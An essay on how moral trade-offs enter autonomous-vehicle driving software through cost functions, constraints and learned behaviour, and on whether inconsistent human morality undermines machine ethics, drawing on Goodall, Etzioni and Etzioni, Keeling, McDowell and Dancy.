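# Programming moral rules into autonomous vehicles when human moral behaviour is inconsistent

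## What a moral rule in a driving program is

An autonomous vehicle is a car that software drives, without a human steering or braking from moment to moment. Whether or not anyone planned it, that software contains a moral algorithm, which is the part that distributes risk and harm among people. Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines act in morally acceptable ways. Some critics think it cannot succeed with cars, because the engineers who write the software and the public it serves do not agree on what is right or reliably do it. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how a car chooses its path.

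### From sensors to a path

While the car moves, the program repeats a cycle that begins with perception. Waymo (2024), which grew out of Google's self-driving project, lists lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar, cameras and audio receivers among its sensors. The software turns their readings into a picture of the surroundings, including where the lane ends, which shape is a cyclist and how fast the cyclist is moving. It then predicts how other road users will move. In its safety report, Waymo (2020) says its software forecasts many possible paths for them and treats a cyclist differently from a car because the two move differently.

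The next step is planning, which *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides into stages. Route planning finds the way from start to destination. Behaviour planning chooses a manoeuvre, such as following, changing lanes or yielding. Trajectory planning then calculates exactly where the car should be at each moment over the next few seconds.

In a common design, which *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) describes, the program generates a number of candidate trajectories in every cycle and scores each one. The scoring formula is the cost function, and the car takes the candidate with the lowest score. A constraint works differently. It is a limit that a path may not break, however good its score. Hu and colleagues write the two together as one optimisation problem:

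minimise J₁(x₁, u₁) + J₂(x₂, u₂) + … + J_N(x_N)

Here x is the state of the car (its position and speed, for instance) at each step, u is the steering and acceleration at that step, and J is the penalty for the step. The last term scores where the car ends up. The constraints require that each state follow from the previous one by the physics of the vehicle, that speed and steering stay within bounds, and that every state lie in free space, where the car touches nothing. The formula has no ethical content until engineers choose what to put into J, how much weight to give each part of it, and which limits to add.

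### Leaving room for a cyclist

Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put this case to 18 specialists in automated driving. A planner might compare these candidates, with costs invented here for illustration:

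| Candidate path | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passengers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the line and pass wide | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 8 |

If every column counts equally, the totals are 7 for squeezing past, 6 for crossing the line and 10 for waiting, so the car crosses the line. Halving the weight on the cyclist's risk changes the totals to 4, 5 and 9.5, and the car squeezes past. Restoring that weight and cutting the weight on delay to a quarter changes them to 7, 6 and 4, and the car waits. Constraints can also have odd effects. With equal weights, a ban on crossing the double line rules out the widest pass, so the car squeezes past, which is the worst outcome for the cyclist. The program needs a further constraint, such as a minimum gap of five feet, to make the car wait.

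Someone in this example has decided how much danger to the cyclist a passenger's saved time is worth, even though no engineer wrote a line about the value of her life. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) uses nearly the same case, a driver crossing the yellow line to give a cyclist more room, and argues that ethics is involved whenever an action moves risk from one person to another. By that test, a driving program makes moral choices constantly. The weights behind those choices are partly guesswork, because comfort and perceived safety are hard to quantify (*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, 2018).

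Changing one term in a driving program can change how the car distributes risk. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated the same planner in 683 traffic scenarios with three different risk costs. An egoistic cost counted only the danger to the car itself, an altruistic cost counted only the danger to others, and a collective cost averaged the two. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other versions stopped and let it pass. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk score by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the score of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk because it shifted so much risk onto the car.

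The other vehicles in these simulations never reacted to the car's actions, and the researchers set by hand how well other road users could anticipate them, so the percentages may not hold on real streets. The result is still a convincing demonstration that choosing a formula means choosing who bears the danger.

### When a crash is unavoidable

Public discussion has mostly concerned a rarer case, the collision dilemma, in which an imagined car cannot avoid a crash and must hit one party or another. The dilemma derives from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* says a real car will probably never have to solve such a problem. It focuses instead on speeding, risky overtaking and short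 following distances, most of which traffic law already covers.

Goodall thinks the trolley problem is too easy because it offers one decision with known results, whereas a car has to act on probabilities and can never identify what is around it with complete certainty. He also doubts that the law will be enough, because statutes are too imprecise for a computer to follow. A car that strictly obeyed the rule against crossing a double yellow line would stay behind a fallen branch until somebody cleared it, even if no traffic was coming.

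In a collision dilemma, every candidate path leads to a collision. The ban on collisions then rules out every path, so the program needs another instruction, even if it is only to brake as hard as possible. If that instruction compares harms, it serves the same purpose as the weights in the cyclist's case, but with far higher stakes.

### Rules people write and habits software learns

"Leave a cyclist five feet or stay behind" is an explicit rule, a written instruction that others can read and check. Software can also learn its behaviour from data. In imitation learning, engineers train a driving system on records of the situations human drivers faced and what they did, adjusting it until it gives the highest probability to the driver's action in each situation. The system learns to leave cyclists whatever gap those drivers left, without anyone having to choose one.

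*A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports how much room drivers left when overtaking a bicycle in city traffic. The average gap was 169 centimetres, but a third of the measured passes were closer than five feet (152 centimetres), a common legal minimum, and the closest was 88 centimetres. The sensor had a limited range and caught only 96 of 315 passes, presumably missing the widest, so drivers as a whole probably left more room than these figures suggest. Even so, a driving program that copied these drivers faithfully would also copy their close passes.

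Machine ethicists call a design top-down if the machine's conduct comes from stated principles, and bottom-up if it comes from examples of human judgement or behaviour. Bottom-up methods include imitation learning, which uses behaviour, and preference elicitation, which asks people to choose between cases in order to model their values. The 
judgements people make in preference elicitation may not match how they behave.

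Hu and colleagues describe a trade-off between planners built from written rules and learned planners. Engineers can verify a rule-based planner, but it copes badly with situations its designers did not foresee. A learned planner adapts better, but its reasons are much harder to inspect. Commercial systems mix the approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories and also supplies signals for validating them. A Waymo executive warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) against competitors' reliance on a single end-to-end learned system.

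Top-down designers need principles, and two kinds recur. Utilitarians judge an act by the total good or harm it produces. Their approach suits a cost function, and Goodall grants that it is easy to compute, but he objects that totals ignore who is harmed. A car that minimised the cost of damage would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, since the helmet makes an expensive brain injury less likely, and so would penalise the careful rider.

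A deontological view judges an act by duties and rights that hold even when breaking them would reduce total harm. These resemble constraints in a program, but constraints have their own problems because a computer applies them literally. A car programmed never to injure a human might fail to brake before a crash because braking would give its passengers whiplash.

Goodall expects cars to need a mixture of approaches and borrows a model from radiation safety, where regulators weigh total benefit against total exposure but also cap each person's dose. A planner can do the same with a cost function and a limit on individual risk. Moral theories correspond only loosely to code, though. For example, the cost function in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) penalizes large differences in risk between individuals, which a pure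 utilitarian would not do.

### Moral rules without a moral agent

None of this requires the car to understand what it is doing. The philosopher James Moor drew the useful distinction in 2006, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it. An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose design keeps it from doing harm, such as a safe autopilot. An explicit ethical agent represents the moral considerations and calculates with them, for instance by estimating the utility of each option. Moor set both apart from a full ethical agent, which can make moral judgements and give reasonable justifications for them, as an ordinary adult can. (He had a further category for machines that merely have ethical effects; the encyclopedia's example is a robot jockey.)

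A car hard-coded to keep a five-foot gap is an implicit ethical agent. A car that estimates the danger to each person nearby and balances those dangers by a stated principle comes close to being an explicit one, though the border is blurry because almost any planner estimates some kind of risk. Neither is a full ethical agent, just as a lift that will not move while its doors are open earns no moral credit for following a rule that protects people. According to the encyclopedia, roboticists who work on ethical machines usually don't claim that the machines are moral agents, and changing a robot's program can very easily replace its ethical rules with unethical ones. Responsibility for the rule therefore stays with the people who write and approve it, which is why their own inconsistency might matter.

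### Three kinds of inconsistency

"People are inconsistent about morality" can mean several things, and they have different consequences for a programmer.

Disagreement means that different people give different moral answers to the same case, as the specialists interviewed by Suryana and colleagues did. One, the only interviewee with a legal background, said the car should stay behind the cyclist because cars should follow traffic rules. Several others said it should overtake despite the double line, some of them for safety, because a slow car frustrates the drivers behind it and may provoke something worse. The interviewers had asked what the car would do, and the interviewees volunteered their opinions about what it should do, so the split doesn't measure expert opinion. Part of the split was also legal rather than moral, since one interviewee expected the car to overtake because British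 law allows drivers to pass a cyclist who is going slowly enough.

Instability is one person giving different answers to the same case at different times or when it is worded differently. For example, a driver might agree in March that a car should "cross the line to give a cyclist room" and deny in April that it should "break the law to get past a cyclist", though the road and the risks are the same. Not every such shift is a fault. As Goodall mentions, people respond differently to pushing a man in front of a trolley and to throwing a switch, even when the number of deaths is the same, and many philosophers think there is a real moral difference between the two.

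The judgement-conduct gap is the difference between what people say is right and what they do. For example, a driver might tell a pollster that cars should leave cyclists at least five feet, then pass one at three feet when running late. Detecting this gap requires data on both judgements and conduct from the same people. The bicycle measurements record only conduct, and some of the drivers who passed close may have seen nothing wrong with it.

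When people disagree, a programmer needs a fair way to choose among their sincere answers. Instability is a bigger problem for anyone running a survey, because the recorded answer may not be the one the person would give next month. The judgement-conduct gap matters when the programmer chooses a data source, because imitation learning will produce a car that drives as people do, while preference elicitation will produce one that drives as they say people should.

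### What "feasible" could mean

Whether a moral algorithm is feasible depends on how good it has to be. The most demanding standard is a set of rules that gives the right answer in every situation a car could meet. This standard assumes codifiability, the idea that general rules can fully state what is morally right. Goodall thought it unclear whether any set of rules could cover everything, and he noted that people have never completely agreed about right and wrong.

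A defensible rule set has to meet a lower standard. The people who write it must be able to state their reasons in public, and they must apply the rules alike to everyone in the same position and correct them when a bad case turns up. "Five feet or wait" could meet this standard even though some of Suryana's interviewees would reject it, because reasonable people can think a rule is mistaken without thinking it is arbitrary.

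The remaining standard is that the car should do better than present drivers. Regulators already use a version of this. As Suryana and colleagues explain, guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) compare automated cars with a model of a "competent and careful" human driver, who is better than the average motorist, in situations such as another vehicle cutting in. But the comparison covers only cases in which everyone gains if the car avoids the crash, so it doesn't settle how much room to give the cyclist when doing so delays somebody else.

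Goodall estimated that it would take 482 million kilometres of driving without a fatal crash to say with 99 per cent confidence that an automated car was safer than a human driver in that respect. He also warns, following the ethicist Patrick Lin, that if deaths among car occupants fell while deaths among cyclists rose, society might find the result unacceptable even with fewer deaths overall.

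## The argument from people's unethical conduct, and replies to it

In June 2016, Harvard philosopher and cognitive scientist Joshua Greene asked for something close to a set of rules that gives the right answer every time. He was commenting in *Science* on surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. Most respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but wanted their own car to protect its passengers. Science News quoted Greene's view that people must make their values "clear and consistent" before they can put them into machines. He wrote that software engineers cannot rely on vague abstractions. They need moral theories, or criteria for training software, that are "sufficiently precise to determine exactly which rights people have" and just as exact about virtue and fair trade-offs.

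The moral philosopher Daniel Callahan answered a few weeks later in *Driverless Cars*, an essay for The Hastings Center, the bioethics institute he had cofounded. He did not think philosophers could do it. He wrote that exactness is rare in ethics and that people who claim it are suspect. He added that the variables will all change over time, and that drivers, manufacturers, purchasers and insurers have different interests and values.

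None of these grounds depends on people behaving badly. Even if everyone behaved ethically, traffic would change, and people could still disagree about how much risk a passenger should bear to protect a pedestrian.

Callahan predicted a messy process in which buyers refuse dangerous cars, insurers charge for uncertain risks and regulators look hard for defects, and he concluded that "there will be no algorithms". He plausibly meant that nobody would derive the cars' software from an exact moral theory. The claim is false if taken literally, because any self-driving car runs software that distributes risk. He thought reducing harm should be the dominant value, and that the parties' interests overlapped enough for them to reach sensible agreements democratically.

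He did set a condition of transparency and "integrity by all concerned". His essay opens with the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a tractor-trailer in May 2016 while its driver-assistance system was on. The public learned of the crash in late June from a federal agency, not from Tesla. Callahan thought the greatest hazard was the amount of money to be made. He treats bad conduct as a threat to honest agreement and never claims that it puts correct rules out of reach.

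### What other critics have claimed

Some writers come closer to that claim. In *Can We Balance Human Ethics And Artificial Intelligence?* (The Innovator, 2017), the journalist Jennifer Schenker remarks that people often don't live by the values they profess (the judgement-conduct gap). She also worries that software may simply reflect the ethics of an overworked programmer racing to meet a deadline at a company that answers to investors. She quotes John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative for the engineers' association IEEE, asking how machines will know what people value if people don't know themselves. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told her he had no great faith that human values are consistent. Even so, Havens called for ethical standards "from the operating system level up", and Goertzel for experiments in simple situations.

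In a chapter of *Rationality and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Grozdanoff, Popov and Serafimova, 2023), Silviya Serafimova writes that the challenges in building autonomous vehicles "derive from people's moral decisions", and she regards them as more moral than computational. Her evidence is that people favour the passenger or the pedestrian depending on whose position they have in mind, which suggests unstable judgement more than wickedness.

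Others call the project impossible or unrealistic for reasons unrelated to people's unethical conduct. In TrustedReviews' *Getting driverless cars to make ethical decisions is ‘impossible’, says Oxford professor*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi called it impossible because the hazards on a road are endless, which is a doubt about whether ethics can be written as rules. A writer for The Conversation thought it unrealistic to expect a car to make an ethical decision that even the most moral human would have no time to make in an accident. But engineers have months to write the software before any accident happens.

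None of these writers argues that because people act unethically, a moral algorithm cannot be correct. Put together, though, their remarks suggest an argument like this:

1. A correct moral algorithm for cars would have to come from the people who code it and the public it serves.
2. Those people do not, overall, act ethically.
3. So the moral algorithm they produce cannot be correct.

How drivers and programmers really behave is a question for evidence, but suppose premise 2 is true. The conclusion still doesn't follow. A driving instructor with a glovebox full of speeding tickets can teach the speed limit correctly. The critic needs another premise to connect bad conduct with bad rules, and there are at least four candidates:

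- Conduct is the only place the rules could come from.
- People who act badly cannot recognise good rules.
- People who act badly will not write good rules, or will not accept them.
- There is no moral standard apart from what people do.

### Conduct as the only source of rules

Some driving software learns its behaviour from human conduct, and for that software the worry is justified. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a car could learn about ethics by watching people drive. One difficulty is that serious cases are rare. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so someone who drove 15,000 miles a year would average one in about 6,000 years. The cases also differ from one another.

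A car trained on the pooled records of millions of drivers might learn to speed, tailgate and engage in road rage. Drivers may also act on reflex in an emergency, so the records might contain little moral judgement to learn from. Etzioni and Etzioni conclude that a machine learns what is common, not what is ethical, by observing people.

This rests on a point that philosophers usually trace to David Hume, that factual statements alone don't imply anything about what ought to be. For example, the fact that many human drivers pass cyclists closely would justify a driverless car in doing the same only if we added the premise that cars may do whatever many drivers do, and hardly anyone would accept that premise once it was stated.

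The gap between "is" and "ought" also affects surveys, because "most people would spare the child" is a fact about people too. *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* raises the problem against the Moral Machine, a website on which millions of visitors chose whom a car should kill, and mentions bots that picked up unethical behaviour from social media data. (Geoff Keeling made a related objection to models that Leon Sütfeld and colleagues built from choices in virtual-reality driving.)

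But the critic's argument has the same gap. It moves from the fact that people behave badly to a conclusion about which rules could be right, so it needs a further premise, just as the argument from common practice does.

People's opinions about how they should drive, and their reasons for them, are another possible source of moral rules. The Oxford Internet Institute, for example, suggested crowdsourcing solutions to moral dilemmas from millions of people, which meant collecting their answers rather than their driving records. In a 2025 book on self-driving cars, reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair look for a way to take account of both ethical theory and lay opinion. They hold that morality is found neither in the "ivory tower" of theory nor simply in what most laypeople think. If theory can correct opinion, programmers don't have to build widespread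 bad habits into the vehicles.

Etzioni and Etzioni's answer is to leave most questions to the law and the rest to an "ethics bot", a program that analyses thousands of a person's acts, infers their moral preferences and applies them to the car's behaviour. If the owner buys recycled paper and gives to an environmental charity, the bot might make the car switch off its engine at stops. The Etzionis compare the bot to a smart thermostat that monitors a household for a week and then keeps the temperature its members like.

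They anticipate the objection that an owner who speeds through school zones would get a car that does so too. They reply that the bot handles only choices the law leaves open, which society has judged not to be significantly harmful. This reply fails for one of their own examples, in which the bot decides whether a car keeps close to the legal limit around pedestrians or gives them a wide margin. An inconsiderate owner would get a car that puts pedestrians at greater risk.

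The bot also faces the problem that people's conduct can differ from their moral judgements. Someone may buy Styrofoam cups because they are cheap and still think it wrong to buy them. Etzioni and Etzioni warn against learning ethics from what people do, but their bot relies on what one person does.

People's unethical conduct is therefore a good reason for engineers not to base a car's safety margins solely on imitating human drivers, but it isn't an argument against rules drawn from other sources.

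### Whether people who act badly can recognise good rules

Philosophers use the term "weakness of will" for knowing what is right and failing to do it. A clear example is a driver who believes speeding is wrong, and might even vote for speed cameras on her own road, but speeds because she is late and feels bad about it afterwards. Her conduct is poor evidence about her judgement, since she couldn't be weak-willed about speeding unless she already thought it wrong.

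Etzioni and Etzioni similarly observe that people with a highly developed sense of right and wrong still misbehave occasionally, and that society responds partly by setting limits on them, such as curfews for teenagers and jail for repeat drug offenders. The people who set those limits are also morally imperfect.

Still, weakness of will can't explain every case. A driver who has passed cyclists at three feet for twenty years without hitting one may come to believe that three feet is plenty. The habit has then damaged the driver's judgement, and the driver would give a bad rule if asked for one. Serafimova's point about perspective also applies, because people tend to find good reasons for whatever protects the position they expect to occupy.

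One remedy comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. For autonomous cars, that means choosing how much room a car should leave when passing a cyclist before learning whether you will be in the car or on the bicycle. Selfish people can take part, because they have no selfish reason to favour the passenger if they might turn out to be the cyclist. The exercise won't correct a false belief about how dangerous it is to pass at three feet, but crash data might.

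Another approach is to choose the judges and the cases carefully. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, want people to be able to trust machines to make correct ethical decisions, and they propose drawing the principles from cases on which ethicists agree. They describe each case by how far each possible action would satisfy or violate certain duties. Ethicists say which action is right, and a learning program searches for a general principle that reproduces all their verdicts and can be applied to new cases.

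Their early work concerned patients who refuse treatment. The program used a few agreed cases to derive the principle that a carer should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or forfeit a large benefit. The principle is explicit, so a doctor can object to it.

Here is how the method might work for the car stuck behind a cyclist, with invented numbers. Suppose the ethicists agree on these cases:

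| Danger that overtaking adds for the cyclist | Time saved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Long | Wait |
| 1 point | Long | Overtake |
| 1 point | Almost none | Wait |

A program could infer that the car should overtake only when the added danger is small and the delay is long. The method uses only the ethicists' verdicts, so nobody has to check how they drive. But the cases don't determine where "small" ends. Cut-offs of two points and four points both fit all three verdicts, but they conflict when overtaking would add three points of danger. The ethicists must then judge another case, and they may not agree on it.

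*Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) calls disagreement among moral philosophers an obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and reports a suggestion that autonomous systems should operate only where there is consensus on the relevant ethics. This is sensible advice for a medical advice system that can refer hard cases to a human. It is much harder to apply to a car behind a cyclist, because anything the car does, including nothing, favours one of the disputed moral views.

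Experts can also agree on a mistaken view. Judith Jarvis Thomson's work in the 1980s helped establish two verdicts that much of the trolley debate took for granted: a bystander may throw the switch, but may not push a man into the trolley's path. Hölzer recounts that Thomson later abandoned the first verdict. A program trained on the earlier consensus would have learned a principle that one of its best-known defenders went on to reject. The Andersons' method can show only that a rule matches expert judgement, not that the judgement is correct.

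Bad conduct gives some reason to distrust a person's judgement, mostly where the person benefits from the rule or has stopped noticing the harm. This is a reason to be careful in choosing whom to ask about moral rules, and under what conditions, but it doesn't support the claim that people who act badly can't recognise good rules.

### Whether people will write good rules, or accept them

The most serious form of the worry is that a programmer can know the right rule and still ship the wrong one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) contrasts people, who have a personal motivation to behave ethically, with machines, whose motivation comes from other actors. The car itself doesn't suffer from weakness of will, so a car with a working five-foot rule won't break it because the passenger has a meeting. But a manager who wants shorter journey times can change the rule to three feet.

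In some ways this makes matters worse, because a single lapse at the company affects every car it runs. It also makes the lapse easier to catch. An inspector can read an explicit rule, whereas millions of drivers passing too close to cyclists mostly leave no record. Correcting a car is also simpler than correcting a person. As Etzioni and Etzioni point out, rewiring an autonomous person's brain would horrify us, but there is no ethical reason not to reprogram a machine that is harming people.

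Callahan's demand for integrity matters most here, because inspection achieves little if the company hides its failures. Schenker's overworked programmer may also have no power to refuse a bad instruction. These are serious reasons to doubt that good rules will be programmed into vehicles without outside pressure, but they don't show that there are no good rules to write.

People may refuse to buy a car whose moral rules they admire. In an early version of their paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon and colleagues give manufacturers and regulators three aims that may conflict: being consistent, not causing public outrage and not discouraging buyers. In the published version, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars*, they see no easy way to design algorithms that reconcile moral values with self-interest,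 though they add that public opinion may shift. Public rejection would not make a solution incorrect, but Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, said it would make ethicists' work useless even if they agreed on the solution.

Klampfer (2022), in *Ethical and Political Dilemmas of Programming Autonomous Vehicles*, treats buyers' reluctance as a coordination problem, in which each person's sensible choice leads to a result that is bad for everyone. Suppose a self-protective car lowers its owner's risk by one unit but adds three units of risk for other people. Each buyer is one unit safer in it, whatever everybody else drives. But if all of them choose it, each buyer's risk falls by one unit because of their own car and rises by three because of the others, leaving them two units worse off.

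The problem in this example can arise without anyone being wicked or confused about morality. Klampfer argues that it is solvable in principle if society is willing to limit consumers' free choice. Bonnefon and colleagues suspected that a law limiting that choice would put people off driverless cars altogether, and so cause more deaths than it prevented if the cars were much safer than human drivers. Klampfer is right that a solution exists, but whether a government could impose one is a political question.

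In an interview with Science News about the surveys, the psychologist Kurt Gray suggested a compromise in which every driverless car protects its own passengers. He predicted that accidents would still decline, because the cars would not speed or be driven by people who were drunk or texting. This would satisfy someone who asks only that cars do better than present drivers, but a pedestrian might reasonably ask why the passengers' safety should come first.

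Stephen Zoepf, who directed Stanford's automotive research centre, saw human failings as a reason to go ahead. "People make all sorts of bad decisions," he said in the Stanford News article *Stanford scholars, researchers discuss key ethical questions self-driving cars present*, and he asked why we wouldn't improve on them if we could. His argument is reasonable for drunkenness and distraction, which few people defend. It is less helpful for the passing distance, because someone must still decide what counts as an improvement.

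### Whether there is any standard apart from practice

Critics can't hold premise 2 if they also take the most radical view, that morality is nothing more than what people do and so an algorithm has nothing to be correct about. To say that people do not act ethically is to judge their conduct by a standard it fails to meet. If conduct were the standard, drivers as a whole could not be unethical, and a car that copied them would be driving correctly.

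The critic could instead say that the standard is what people profess. Premise 2 then makes sense, since people can fall short of the values they profess, but those values also give the algorithm a standard to meet. Or the critic could deny that anything is right or wrong. That is a respectable position in philosophy, but it applies equally to human drivers, traffic laws and the critic's own complaint about bad behaviour, so it gives no special reason to doubt machine ethics.

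This reply is good, but it doesn't establish much. Everyone in the debate can agree that road rage is wrong without knowing how to compare a death with a disabling injury. The standard we use to call drivers unethical may be too incomplete to settle the hard trade-offs.

Serafimova discusses an exchange which shows that the obvious standard settles little. Derek Leben proposed a collision algorithm, based on Rawls, that chooses the action giving the worst-off person the best chance of survival. Keeling replied with several difficult cases. In one, swerving left will certainly leave the passenger with a lifelong debilitating injury, while swerving right carries a 1 per cent chance of death and a 99 per cent chance of no injury. Leben's algorithm swerves left because that makes survival certain, but many passengers would surely take the 1 per cent risk.

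Another of Keeling's cases concerns two people, Anne and Bob:

| Action | Anne's chance of survival | Bob's chance of survival | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | 0% | 70% | 0.70 |
| Swerve right | 60% | 1% | 0.61 |

A utilitarian who counts lives swerves left, because that saves more people on average. Leben's algorithm swerves right, because the worst-off person then has a 1 per cent chance of survival instead of none. Keeling describes a third option, a weighted lottery that gives both people the highest equal chance. If p is the probability of swerving left, Anne survives with probability 0.60(1 − p) and Bob with probability 0.70p + 0.01(1 − p). Setting the two equal gives p ≈ 0.457, so the car swerves left about 46 per cent of the time and each person has a 32.6 per cent chance of survival.

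All three rules treat people impartially, and it is hard to see how more virtuous programmers would settle the choice between them. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that researchers are mistaken to use moral dilemmas as benchmarks for whether an algorithm acts ethically. Anne and Bob's case, at least, would make a poor benchmark, because there is no agreed answer to compare the algorithm's choice with.

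When values conflict and there is no unique right answer, the developer still has to choose, as a response to Jack Stilgoe in *How Driverless Cars Think* (Issues in Science and Technology) points out. Etzioni and Etzioni would let the car pick at random in such once-in-a-million cases, with no-fault insurance to cover the harm. A coin toss would give Anne and Bob survival chances of 30 and 35.5 per cent respectively. The coin toss is close to Keeling's lottery, but a utilitarian would object that it saves fewer people on average than always swerving left.

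## Arguments that morality cannot be written as rules

Leben, Keeling and the utilitarian disagree about Anne and Bob, but they all think a formula could settle the case. Some philosophers doubt that any formula could. On their view, even if every engineer were kind, fair and honest, and the public agreed with them about how cars should behave, the engineers couldn't write down everything they know about right and wrong, so a car that followed their rules would make moral mistakes that the engineers would not.

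### Virtue as a way of seeing

The moral philosopher McDowell (1979) gave an influential version of this view in *Virtue and Reason*, though he wasn't writing about machines. He argues that a kind person's knowledge is a reliable sensitivity to what each situation requires, something like perception. This takes more than being gentle with people's feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that somebody has a right, and a kind person has to notice this even when respecting the right will upset someone else. McDowell concludes that kindness can't be separated from fairness, and that the virtues are a single ability to recognise what a situation demands.

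If the ability to make good moral decisions consisted of general principles, each good decision would follow from a principle and a fact. A rule-based planner works this way. For example, if the rule is to leave a cyclist at least five feet when passing, and passing now would leave four, the car waits. McDowell thinks it implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook can be reduced to such principles. However subtle the code, he argues, its own author will find cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because no universal formula captured her view to begin with.

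For example, a cyclist might stop on the verge and wave the car past, leaving a gap of four feet. The engineers add an exception for cyclists who have stopped and waved. Then the car meets a seven-year-old who has stopped and is waving to a friend across the road. The engineers can add an exception for her, but if McDowell is right, new cases will always require more exceptions.

John McDowell objects to treating every moral judgement as a weighing of reasons. When a courageous person stands her ground, he argues, the danger is "silenced" rather than outweighed, so she doesn't see it as a reason to leave at all. By contrast, a simple cost function for a car overtaking a cyclist always gives some weight to the passenger's delay, so a long enough delay could justify almost any danger to the cyclist. Engineers can imitate silencing with a constraint that makes the delay irrelevant whenever the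 gap would be under five feet. But they have to fix the conditions in advance, whereas McDowell's virtuous person sees in the particular case which considerations no longer count as reasons.

McDowell calls it a prejudice about rationality to assume that a person who can't state her principle must be judging arbitrarily. He attacks this assumption with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone told to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and won't admit to a mistake. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted our rule, but it also fitted whatever he was really doing. So even where a formula exists, a finite stretch of correct behaviour can't establish that some inner mechanism guarantees the next step. McDowell thinks that if arithmetic can be rational without evidence of such a mechanism, moral judgement can be too.

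A finite set of correct examples also does not guarantee what a trained car will do next. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* gives the hypothetical example of an image classifier that mistakes a green apple for a pear because all the apples in its training data were red. Those examples fitted "round red fruit" as well as they fitted "apple".

There are good replies to McDowell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that if Wittgenstein's argument limits rules in ethics, it seems to limit them wherever people reason or apply concepts. A Kantian could happily accept a moral law with the same standing as a basic rule of logic, and so could a programmer. Nobody concludes from the example that computers can't add. (A computer that stores numbers in 16 bits may indeed go astray, adding 2 to 32,766 and getting −32,768, but engineers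 can say exactly when this will happen.)

The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge respond to the comparison between moral judgement and perception. A fluent speaker can see that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar is a system of rules. Similarly, a good driver may see at once that she should hold back, and there may still be a rule that explains why, though that doesn't mean anyone can write the rule down.

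### Reasons that change sides

Generalists are philosophers who think morality is best understood through principles, and particularists deny this. Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, holds that moral thought "in no way depends on a suitable provision" of moral principles (quoted in PhilPapers' *moral particularism*).

His main argument starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark. The humour may be a reason to make the remark if the audience will enjoy it, and a stronger reason if the mood is too gloomy. If the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason at all to make it.

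Driving has similar cases. A cyclist's glance over her shoulder is often a reason not to overtake, because she may be about to turn. If she then moves in to the kerb and beckons, the glance shows that she has seen the car, and it becomes a reason to overtake. Dancy rejects what he calls the kitchen scale model, in which each consideration weighs the same wherever it appears, as it does in a cost function with fixed weights.

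McKeever and Ridge reply that holism doesn't rule out principles, because there may be rules for how context changes a reason. A planner could add 3 to the cost of overtaking if the cyclist glances back and drifts outwards, and subtract 1 if she glances back and beckons. The glance would then count against overtaking in the first case and for it in the second, and anyone could still read the rule. McKeever and Ridge find the same structure in Kant, for whom a person's happiness arguably counts in favour of an action only if the moral law permits it.

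Dancy answers that if holism is true, any moral principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists deny this, and say that whether principles hold by accident depends on what moral properties are, not on whether reasons vary. An engineer could accept a principle that had held by accident on every road her cars had used, but she would have no reason to expect it to hold on the next one.

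Particularists tend to deny that any finite formula could turn all the reasons in a situation into a verdict, which is what a cost function is supposed to do. Selim Berker argues that this denial leaves them unable to explain what a reason is. They say a reason "counts in favour" of an action, but he finds it hard to make sense of counting unless reasons combine in some way. If they accept a finite formula for combining reasons, he adds, they are committed to many exceptionless principles.

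McKeever and Ridge argue that practical wisdom is possible only if morality is patterned. They think a wise person can judge new cases reliably only if there is a finite number of reasons, and a finite number of things that can strengthen or cancel them in regular ways. Critics reply that this exaggerates how wise anyone is, since moral skill may fail in completely new circumstances.

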